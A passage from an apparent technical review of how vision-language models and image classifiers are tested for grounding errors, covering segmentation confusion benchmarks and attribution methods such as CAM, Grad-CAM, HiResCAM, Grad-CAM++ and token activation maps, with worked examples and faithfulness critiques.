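| "yellow taxi" | Should return nothing | Should mask the taxi |

The models tested were segmentation VLMs such as LISA, which connect a language model to a mask generator, so the results don't apply directly to SAM or Grounding DINO used alone.

Li and colleagues measure errors with a confusion mask score. Let *M* be the number of pixels in the object that is really there, *C* the number of those pixels that the wrong mask covers, and *N* the number of pixels it covers elsewhere:

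confusion mask score = (3*C* + *N*) / 3*M*

Suppose the taxi fills 1,000 pixels and a model, given the phrase "blue bus", returns a mask that covers 800 of them and 300 pixels elsewhere. The score is (2,400 + 300) / 3,000 = 0.9. A mask of the same size entirely outside the taxi would score 0.37, and no mask would score 0. The weighting penalizes mistaking the taxi for the bus more than marking a random patch of road.

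A second measure, ΔIoU, is the IoU of the model's mask for "blue bus" in the original image minus the overlap between a wrong mask and the object that is there. Higher is better. The table gives both measures for direct descriptions, which make up about three quarters of the benchmark.

| Model | Confusion score, original image | Confusion score, edited image | ΔIoU, phrase changed | ΔIoU, image changed |
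|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| PixelLM-13B | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Li and colleagues conclude that changing the image misleads models more than changing the phrase. The confusion scores support this, averaging 0.62 on edited images and 0.40 on originals. The ΔIoU averages are much closer, at 0.40 for a changed image and 0.42 for a changed phrase, and Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner show the opposite pattern. ΔIoU is also harder to interpret, because a model with an IoU of 0.8 on the real bus and 0.3 on the taxi gets the same score of 0.5 as a model with an IoU of only 0.5 on the bus that correctly ignores the taxi.

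Small objects were the hardest. LISA-7B's confusion score on edited images was 0.99 for small objects and 0.60 for large ones. Li and colleagues reduced this confusion by fine-tuning a model on pairs like these, including cases where the right output is no mask. The resulting model, RobustSeg, had the lowest confusion scores of all the models, but its score of 0.40 on edited images means that it still often masked the replacement.

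The benchmark itself depends partly on a segmentation model. Grounded SAM, which combines Grounding DINO with SAM, produced the reference masks for the edited images, and people then discarded examples with visible faults. This approach was reasonable because the researchers could give Grounded SAM the name of the new object.

### Changing what the object looks like

*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the object in place and changes its surface, surroundings or material. Its benchmark, CAFE, pairs each of 2,146 edited images with a phrase that fits the object and a misleading phrase. The percentages show how often each system returned a mask for the misleading phrase. Grounded SAM 2 combines Grounding DINO with SAM 2. In the last column, GPT-5.5 chooses phrases for SAM 3 and inspects the masks.

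| Edit and example | Misleading phrase | Images | SAM 3 | Grounded SAM 2 | SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface: a suitcase with a giraffe pattern | "giraffe" | 1,111 | 10.3% | 90.5% | 8.1% |
| Surroundings: a teddy bear in snow | "polar bear" | 593 | 7.9% | 98.1% | 12.0% |
| Material: an aeroplane made of cloud | "real airplane" | 442 | 66.3% | 99.3% | 29.2% |
| All | | 2,146 | 21.2% | 94.5% | 13.5% |

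Grounded SAM 2 accepted almost every misleading phrase. Liang and colleagues set its threshold to 0.2 because that value worked best on ordinary photographs, but it lets weak matches through. SAM 2 then outlines whatever is in the box without checking that it matches the phrase. A higher threshold would reject more wrong phrases but would also miss more real objects.

SAM 3 did much better on surfaces and surroundings. When it accepted a wrong phrase, it nearly always masked the edited object, and the mask was accurate. Raising the IoU required for a match from 0.3 to 0.7 barely changed the results. A clean outline therefore doesn't show that the name is right. In 37.8% of the material edits, SAM 3 failed to find the object under its correct name and masked it under the wrong one.

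The 66.3% for material edits probably overstates how often SAM 3 misidentifies what an image shows. Most people would call the cloud an aeroplane-shaped cloud, and the phrase "real airplane" is wrong only because of the word "real". Other phrases in this group, such as "living dove" and "functional blender", also depend on the adjective. SAM 3 may have matched the noun to the shape and given the adjective little weight. The 10.3% is more relevant to a test that puts a strange pattern on a familiar animal.

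Adding GPT-5.5 cut errors on material edits by more than half but raised errors from 7.9% to 12.0% when the surroundings changed. The check also uses another VLM, which may have the same priors as the one under study.

These errors can distort an experiment. Suppose a researcher replaces the bat with a baguette to see whether a VLM still answers "a bat", and checks the edit by giving a segmenter the phrase "baseball bat". If the segmenter masks the baguette, the researcher may throw away a good edit, or count the VLM's wrong answer as correct. The batter's pose and the stadium could have misled both models, so their agreement would not be independent evidence that the object is a bat.

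A click or a hand-drawn box avoids the problem because the segmenter doesn't have to name the object. If the edit preserves the outline, the researcher can reuse the mask from the original photograph, as Liang and colleagues did. If a text prompt is unavoidable, trying both "baseball bat" and "baguette" shows whether the segmenter can tell them apart in that image. Someone still has to look at the results, especially when an edit removes an object without replacing it, as with the wheels erased from under a skateboard. HalluSegBench always inserts a similar object and CAFE always leaves the object visible, so neither provides an error rate for that case.

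## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

An attribution map, unlike a segmenter's mask, depends on the answer because it explains a target score, a single number such as the logit of "bat". Class activation maps and Grad-CAM are among the most widely used attribution maps. They come from research on image classifiers, where the mathematics is easiest to follow.

Those classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each location. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger patterns such as a wheel or a face. A layer usually has hundreds of feature maps, called channels.

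### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map (CAM) for CNNs with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean. A single linear layer then multiplies each mean by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives the score of a class:

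score = Σₖ wₖ × mean(Aₖ)

Averaging over locations and summing over channels can happen in either order. The score is therefore also the mean, over all locations (i, j), of this map:

CAM(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

Suppose that for the class "baseball bat", a channel that responds to smooth wood has a weight of 3 and a channel that responds to grass has a weight of −1. Where the wood channel has a value of 2 and the grass channel has a value of 1, the map's value is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where the wood channel is 0 and the grass channel is 2, the map's value is 3 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2. Averaging the map over the whole grid gives exactly the classifier's score, so for this type of network the map breaks down the score by location.

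Each class has its own weights, so one photograph has a different map for each class. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

Zhou and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. They drew a box around the largest connected area where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. On the ImageNet localisation benchmark, a guess is correct only if both the label and the box's location are right. Their best system got all five of its guesses wrong on 37.1% of images, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained on boxes. The CAM network was trained only on image labels, so its feature maps contained a good deal of information about location without direct training on it.

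CAM's drawback is that it requires the network to end in pooling and one linear layer. Many CNNs of the time, such as VGG16, ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. To apply CAM, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with the required ones and retrained the network on 1.3 million images. This usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, and the resulting map explained the rebuilt network rather than the original.

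### From learned weights to gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made the rebuilding unnecessary. CAM takes each channel's weight from the final layer. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) estimates the weight from the gradient of the target score:

1. Run the model on the image and choose a target score *y* and a convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of *y* with respect to every entry of that layer's feature maps.
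3. Average the gradient over all Z locations in each channel. This gives one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replace negative values with zero: Grad-CAM(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and rescale it for display.

On a network with the final layers that CAM requires, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM after rescaling, apart from the cut-off at zero. The score depends on each feature map only through its mean, so the gradient at every location, and therefore the average gradient, is wₖ/Z. The factor 1/Z is the same for every channel, so rescaling the map removes it.

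The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it works for any differentiable score. Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit, but Lerma and Lucas (2022) note in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that some implementations use the softmax probability. The probability of "bat" also rises when the logit of "glove" falls, so a map of that probability can highlight evidence against "glove", which a map of the "bat" logit would leave out.

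A map also doesn't show whether the model gives the answer a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a cat and a dog, so that VGG16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still fell on the cat and the dog, although the model gave both labels probabilities close to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to the noise. It also means that Grad-CAM can produce a convincing map for "bat" when the model gives "bat" a probability close to zero.

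### Layer, upsampling and the positive cut-off

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend using the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM. Its channels respond to whole objects or parts of objects, and its feature maps retain spatial information that the fully connected layers after it lose. When they moved to earlier layers of VGG16 and AlexNet, the maps for "tiger cat" got progressively worse at locating the cat, because filters in those layers respond to local details such as edges.

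The last layer is also the coarsest, with feature maps that are 14 × 14 in VGG16 and sometimes 7 × 7 in other networks. Software enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest values. The smooth outlines in a typical heatmap come from this interpolation and contain no information about the shape of the evidence.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) worked out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* how much the grid limits precision. An object covers about the same fraction of the grid's cells as it does of the image. The brightest point of an enlarged map is always at the centre of a cell, so an object that lies between centres can't contain it, however good the weights are. To be sure of containing a centre, the object has to span about two cells in each direction, or four in total.

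The diagonal bat from earlier is 400 pixels long and 30 thick, so it fills 1.5% of the 896 × 896 image. That is the area of about three cells on a 14 × 14 grid and less than one on a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell of the 14 × 14 grid is 64 pixels wide, more than twice the bat's thickness, so a bright cell over the bat would also cover jersey or grass.

Combining the last layer with an earlier, finer one can help locate small objects. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' tests, the share of maps whose brightest point fell on the object rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

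The cut-off at zero is a separate choice that discards negative values, which mark locations where the weighted features count against the target. Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing the cut-off raised the error in locating ImageNet objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to use it when locating objects, but a weaker one when explaining an answer, because evidence against an answer also affects its score. If a second player's glove lowers the "bat" logit, the cut-off makes the glove look the same as irrelevant grass. Selvaraju and colleagues recover such regions by reversing the sign of the gradient, which highlights those whose removal should raise the target score.

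### Where averaging goes wrong

Averaging the gradient assumes that a channel matters equally at every location. When it doesn't, Grad-CAM can highlight a location that has no effect on the score. Suppose a network has one channel with four cells, the feature map is [[4, 0], [0, 2]], and the score is 4 times the lower-right entry, or 8. The gradient is [[0, 0], [0, 4]], and its mean is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 1 and returns [[4, 0], [0, 2]], so the upper-left cell gets the highest value.

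Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and the feature map entry by entry, then adds up the channels:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

| Cell | Feature | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Fall in score if the feature is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
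| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Grad-CAM is brightest at the upper-left cell, which has no effect on the score. HiResCAM gives [[0, 0], [0, 8]], whose entries add up to the score of 8. The gradient contained the location of the evidence, but Grad-CAM lost it by averaging the gradient over the four cells.

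Draelos and Carin argue that multiplying a feature map by a single number, as Grad-CAM does, can brighten the map, dim it or reverse its signs, but can't change the relative size of its entries. If the model uses a channel's response in one corner of the image but not in another, Grad-CAM can't represent the difference.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues put a bound on the resulting error. Let G hold the gradient at every location in every channel, and let W hold the weights that a method uses in its place. If the features change slightly, by ΔA, the weights mispredict the change in the score by at most

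‖G − W‖ × ‖ΔA‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. HiResCAM uses the gradient itself, so its error is zero for small changes. For Grad-CAM the error is zero only if the gradient is flat within every channel. In the four-cell example, W is 1 everywhere, so G − W has three entries of −1 and one of 3, and ‖G − W‖ is √12, or about 3.5.

An accurate gradient can still give a wrong explanation. Suppose the score in the example were 8 whenever the lower-right entry was at least 1, and fell in proportion to the entry below that. Because the entry is 2, a small change would have no effect, and the gradient would be zero everywhere. Both maps would be blank, although setting the entry to 0 would remove the whole score. This problem is called gradient saturation. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review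 of 57 papers on class activation mapping, lists it among the recurring weaknesses of gradient-based methods. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) adds that sensitivity to small changes in a region doesn't show that the region is sufficient for the output.

### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different fault. Grad-CAM often highlights only part of an object, or only some of the objects when an image contains several of the same kind. The paper illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, which respond to an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. If the gradient is 1 wherever a map responds, the channel weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest response almost disappears from the combined map.

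Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ αₖ(i, j) × max(0, ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

In the illustration, suitable values of α give all three feature maps a weight of 1. For real networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive α from second and third derivatives of the score.

Lerma and Lucas dispute both the derivation and its effect. The derivation treats α as a constant although it depends on the features. They compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer is α = x. Under the usual assumptions, the formula in actual use reduces to

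α = 1 / (2 + gradient × sum of the feature map)

The second term in the denominator is usually small, so α is close to ½ almost everywhere. For one image in VGG16, most values lay between 0.48 and 0.53. Across 10,000 images, the denominator sometimes came close to zero, which made a few values extreme, as low as about −1.4 million.

If α is ½ throughout, the weights in the three-map illustration are again proportional to 15, 4 and 2, so the intended correction is lost. Grad-CAM++ then amounts to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed before averaging. Lerma and Lucas conclude that this change accounts for most of the improvement others had reported for Grad-CAM++. They also found that some software labelled "Grad-CAM" already removes the negative gradients, so two programs with the same name can produce different maps.

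Grad-CAM++ doesn't correct the four-cell example either. It still assigns one weight to the whole channel, and with only one channel, every positive weight gives the same map after rescaling.

### Which networks have a guarantee

HiResCAM recovers the score in the four-cell example because the score is a weighted sum of the features. Draelos and Carin prove that it also does so for any CNN with only one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. The gradient of the score is then that layer's weights, so the products in a HiResCAM map are the terms the network added up, and they sum to the score apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the image.

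| What follows the chosen layer | Example | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Matches the score calculation | Same map as Grad-CAM |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | A modified ResNet-34 | No guarantee | Matches the score calculation |
| Anything more complex | VGG16, or an earlier layer of any of these networks | No guarantee | No guarantee |

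In the first row, the gradient is constant within each channel, so averaging it loses no information. Many standard classifiers are in this row, so comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at their last layer would show no difference.

Modern VLMs belong in the last row because all the language model's layers come after the image encoder. The encoder is usually a transformer, which is built from attention layers. Eshghi and colleagues point out that convolution keeps information local by design, whereas attention moves it between distant patches. Grad-CAM can still produce a map for such a model, but no theorem connects the map's bright areas to the evidence the model used. Applying Grad-CAM to generated text also requires choosing which token's score to explain.

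Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to cells of the last feature map, not to pixels. Each cell can depend on a patch of the image much larger than the area it occupies in the enlarged map.

### Better explanations and better outlines

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on 1,449 photographs, using two networks from the second row of the table. Grad-CAM's maps always differed from the terms that made up the score, while HiResCAM's maps matched them exactly, as the proof already guaranteed.

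Their other results are more informative. After choosing the best threshold for each method, they compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. On the modified ResNet-34, Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. On a modified DenseNet-121, the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%. For most types of object, crowd workers also judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object than HiResCAM's. For sofas, 80% of judgements favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

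Grad-CAM's maps were therefore more plausible, meaning closer to what a person would point to, while HiResCAM's were more faithful, meaning they showed what the network used. Draelos and Carin conclude that IoU should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. If a model recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their method reduces the gradient to its strongest spatial patterns. A single pattern holds only 30% to 35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries), so the method loses much of the information about small changes. They measured lift, the share of a map's brightness that falls on the object divided by the object's share of the image. On brain scans with tumours, single-layer maps had a lift of 1.65 for Grad-CAM, 2.02 for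 HiResCAM and 2.19 for the reduced gradient. The reduced gradient located tumours best, although it describes the network less exactly than HiResCAM does.

Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network identified lung abnormalities. For the same network and scan, HiResCAM highlights the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the misleading Grad-CAM map might reject a model that was using the right organ.

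### Highlighting what the network cannot use

Such maps can be tested on a network that is known to be unable to use part of the image, even if the rest of its behavior isn't understood. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a version of VGG16 that can't use the bottom of the image. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed at zero all weights for the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the feature maps. Because filters overlap, the upper rows still depend on some pixels lower in the image, but the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no effect on the output.

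The network still worked reasonably well, with a correct top prediction for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image has one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable part. The images in one set combine pieces of two photographs, and those in the other come from an image generator.

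They measured how much of each map lay in the unusable part by dividing the square root of the sum of squared values there by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives this ratio multiplied by 100. A correct map would score 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
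| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradients weighted by the features | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Score when the channel masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights found by optimisation | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the features, without a target score | 51.7 | 55.8 |
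| HiResCAM | Gradient at each location | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Seven of the eight methods highlighted an animal that could not have influenced the answer. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, so gradients alone can't be the cause. All seven methods scale each feature map as a whole. If a channel responds to fur, and fur in the upper part of the image raises the score, the method also brightens the fur at the bottom. The effect is moderate for most methods. Grad-CAM's 22.7 corresponds to about 5% of the map's squared brightness, but a viewer couldn't tell which 5% to disregard.

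Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler, untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. If the lower half is disconnected and there are more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black. But in an untrained network, the weighted sum is about as likely to be positive as negative at any location, and the cut-off keeps only the positive values, so the average has to be above zero. The experiment with the trained network is therefore better evidence of how the method behaves in practice.

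HiResCAM's score of 0 is also less impressive than it looks. The disconnected rows have a gradient of zero, so its map is blank there by construction, and it avoids Grad-CAM's error of highlighting evidence that the network couldn't have used. But the map is blank over 61% of the image, and only 24% of the image has no effect on the output. HiResCAM therefore leaves out the remaining 37%, where pixels can influence the answer through neighbouring cells.

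### Early use on visual question answering

Researchers applied these maps to questions about images almost from the start. Zhou and colleagues included a few examples in their CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a model in which a CNN encoded the image, a recurrent network (one that reads the words in order) encoded the question, and a classifier chose among 1,000 fixed answers. Each answer had its own score, so Grad-CAM needed no changes.

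In one example, the question is about the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" covers the lower part, the map for "yellow" covers the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. In another, one version of the model answers "Tennis ball" to the question "What is the person hitting?", although its map doesn't highlight the ball. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that the model answered from context, as a VLM might do with the batter and his bat. That is plausible, but they can't establish it from the map, and would have had to erase the ball and ask the question again.

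In a related case, Selvaraju et al. did follow up a map with an intervention. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, the retrained classifier's accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement was evidence, independent of the maps, that the original classifier had relied on gender.

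They also compared Grad-CAM with human attention maps from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). Das and colleagues showed people a blurred photograph, a question and its correct answer, and asked them to sharpen as few areas as possible so that someone else could answer. Other people answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, almost as many as from the originals (80.0%).

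Das and colleagues compared two maps by reducing both to 14 × 14 cells, ranking the cells by brightness and computing the correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On 1,374 pairs of questions and images, Grad-CAM's average correlation with the human maps was 0.136.

| Map compared with the human maps | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
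| Random map | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.136 |
| Attention maps built into two other models | 0.246 to 0.264 |
| A fixed bright spot in the centre | 0.458 |
| Predicted eye movements, without the question | 0.497 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 |

The correlation with human attention maps, 0.136, is above chance but small, although Selvaraju and colleagues describe the model as surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions. A fixed spot in the centre of every image has a correlation more than three times as high, because people tend to photograph and ask about things in the middle. Some of the model's correlation may come from the same tendency. When Das and colleagues kept only human maps without a positive correlation with the central spot, the correlations for the built-in attention maps fell to between 0.038 and 0.114.

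The correlation with the human maps measures plausibility, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM is faithful. If the model based its answer on the stadium while people sharpened the bat, a perfectly faithful map would have a low correlation. A method that always highlighted the most likely object would score well without using the model. The human maps also record areas that were enough for a person to answer, and a model might need less of the image or different areas. The gap between 0.136 and 0.264 doesn't show that attention maps are the better method, because the figures come from different models.

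A more direct test is to compare a map with the effects of covering parts of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for an image classifier on 2,510 photographs, covering one patch at a time and recording the fall in the score. The rank correlation with these falls was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which computes gradients for individual pixels. Grad-CAM's ranking still differed greatly from the measured effects. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, since covering a patch creates an unnatural image and misses evidence that also appears elsewhere in the photograph.

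## Attribution maps for generated answers

A Grad-CAM map explains one number, which is easy to choose when a model gives one score to each answer in a fixed list. A VLM that writes "He is holding a wooden bat" computes a new set of logits for every token, and no single logit represents the whole answer. Maps for different words can also look alike, and after dozens of layers a visual token may no longer represent only its own patch.

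### Choosing the target score

The answer has to stay fixed while a method explains it, because changing the image could otherwise change the wording and make the scores impossible to compare. Xing and colleagues append the finished answer to the question and run the model once to get the probability of every token in the answer. The table shows invented probabilities for the batter's photograph and a fully blurred copy. The last column shows each token's contribution to the log-likelihood ratio.

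| Token | With the photograph | With the blurred copy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| holding | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wooden | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 |
| bat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

A map for the logit of "bat", the obvious target, leaves out whatever in the image led the model to write "wooden". This is because "wooden" is already in the fixed text before "bat", where it makes "bat" likely even without the photograph.

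The log-probability of the whole answer covers every word, including those that only affect phrasing. In the table, the photograph raises the log-probability of "He" more than that of "bat", so part of the map would explain why the sentence begins with "He". *From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLaVA-CAM, which instead adds up the logits of all the answer tokens. That sum has the further weakness that it can rise without any change in the probabilities.

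Xing and colleagues keep only the tokens whose log ratio exceeds a threshold and use the sum of their log-probabilities as the target. They always exclude the first token because it often determines the sentence's structure. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 keeps "wooden" and "bat", but a threshold of 1 keeps only "wooden", so the map explains the material instead of the object. Applied literally, the rule leaves no target for a one-token answer such as "bat", since its only token is the first. In their tests, this selection beat the log-probability of the whole answer on four of six measures, mostly by small margins.

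The remaining option is the difference between the logits of two answers. To see what it changes, suppose the logits from the earlier example (5 for "bat", 3 for "glove" and 1 for "ball") are sums of contributions from three parts of the photograph.

| Part of the photograph | "bat" | "glove" | "ball" | "bat" minus "glove" | Effect on log-probability of "bat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bat | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |
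| Uniform and stadium | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A second player's glove | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.12 |

The uniform and stadium contribute 2 to the logit of "bat", so a map of that logit highlights them. They contribute just as much to the logit of "glove", so they contribute nothing to the difference between the two. The result depends on which word "bat" is compared with. If nothing in the photograph supports "umbrella", the bat contributes 3 to the difference between "bat" and "umbrella", and the uniform and stadium contribute 2, because a stadium favours a bat over an umbrella.

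The last column estimates the effect of each part from the gradient of the log-probability, which is a weighted set of such differences:

gradient of log P(bat) = Σ P(word) × (gradient of the "bat" logit − gradient of the word's logit)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the log-probability compares "bat" with every alternative, each weighted by its probability. Its values are small because the model is already confident.

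| Target score | Question the map answers |
|---|---|
| Logit of "bat" | What raises the score of "bat", even if it raises "glove" as well? |
| Log-probability of the whole answer | What makes this exact sentence likely, including its wording? |
| Log-probability of the image-dependent words | What supports the words that become less likely when the photograph is blurred? |
| "bat" minus "glove" | What favours a bat over a glove? |

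For a wrong answer, the difference is usually the most useful target because it isolates the evidence that led the model to choose the wrong word over the right one, but the researcher must already know the right word.

### Separating a word from related words

A map for one word often highlights objects that belong to another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, give an example from Qwen2-VL-2B, in which the map for "fork" is also bright on the plate that the caption had mentioned earlier. Their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), estimates the part of a map that it shares with earlier words and subtracts it:

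1. Take the vector fⱼ at each visual token's position after the last layer, and the output weights w of the target word (the row of the final matrix that produces its logit). The raw map is A(j) = max(0, fⱼ · w).
2. Make a map Aₖ in the same way for every earlier token k in the question and the answer.
3. Measure how closely each earlier token is related to the target word by applying the same weights to the vector at the token's own position: rₖ = max(0, fₖ · w). Set rₖ to zero if the token is identical to the target.
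4. Average the earlier maps, weighted by relatedness, to get the interference map: E(j) = Σₖ rₖAₖ(j) / Σₖ rₖ.
5. Find the scale s that minimises Σⱼ (A(j) − sE(j))². The solution is s = Σⱼ A(j)E(j) / Σⱼ E(j)².
6. Filter A − sE for noise and replace negative values with zero.

The next table shows the subtraction for "bat" in the answer "The batter is holding a bat". The relatedness is 3 for "batter", 1 for "holding" and 0 for the other words. The scale s is 39/54, or about 0.72.

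| Area | Map for "bat" | Map for "batter" | Map for "holding" | Interference map | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batter's body | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | −1.1, set to 0 |
| Bat | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Crowd | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction reduces the body's score from almost as high as the bat's to zero. The result looks much better, but the method assumes that anything the words share is interference. If the model inferred the bat from the batter's uniform and stance, TAM has deleted real evidence for "bat".

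The noise filter has a similar tradeoff, since it removes specks but also weakens thin objects. Raw maps contain isolated bright tokens, usually in clusters of one to five. The filter sorts the nine values in each window of 3 × 3 tokens and averages them, with the most weight on the median. If the background is dark and the weights sum to 1, a vertical bat one token wide keeps about 14% of its brightness because it fills only three of the nine places in a window, while an area wider than the window keeps all of its brightness.

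Li and colleagues attribute the overlap to earlier words interfering with later ones. As evidence, they report that the maps of related words lie closer together. The correlation between relatedness and distance was weak for random pairs (−0.16) and stronger for the most closely related pairs (−0.36). But the image usually comes before the question, and each position receives information only from the positions up to it. The answer therefore can't alter the vectors at the visual tokens, and the map for "fork" would be the same if the caption had never mentioned a plate. A more likely cause is that related words have similar output weights, or that the same image patch, such as part of a laid table, supports both words. Subtracting the shared part can still be useful for comparing words.

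A larger problem is that these maps are computed from vectors that don't affect the answer. The answer's logits come from the vector at the final text position, and no later layer uses the vectors that the last layer outputs at the visual tokens. Li and colleagues treat Grad-CAM as equivalent to the raw map in step 1, because the gradient of a logit with respect to the vector that produces it is the word's output weights. That is true at the text position where the word is generated, but at the visual tokens the gradient after the last layer is zero. TAM therefore shows which visual tokens encode something close to "bat", but not whether the model used them.

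Li and colleagues also ran what they call a placebo test, replacing each target word's map with that of a random earlier word. The overlap with the target object's mask fell from 27.4% to 6.2%. The drop shows that the maps are specific to their words, but not that the highlighted tokens caused the model to generate those words.

### Whether a visual token stays in its place

Every map drawn from visual tokens relies on the assumption that a token's information comes from its own patch. Some evidence supports this. In LLaVA, the two-layer network between the encoder and the language model converts each token separately. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) concludes that the visual tokens inside its language model still represent specific patches, and uses them to draw maps of concepts such as "dog". TAM's placebo test also supports the assumption,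 because the maps for different words could not fall on different objects if every token held a similar mixture of the whole image.

However, tokens also hold much information from outside their own patches, as the cropping experiment in *ResVision* found. Some tokens also attract attention regardless of what their patches show. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined how strongly text tokens attend to visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Certain irrelevant visual tokens, which the paper calls visual attention sinks, received high attention whichever word the model was processing. Their vectors had extreme values in the same two of the 4,096 dimensions as the marker that opens every text, which is known to attract attention while carrying little meaning. Removing these tokens barely affected the model's performance, so a map of raw attention can be brightest at places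 that matter little to its answers.

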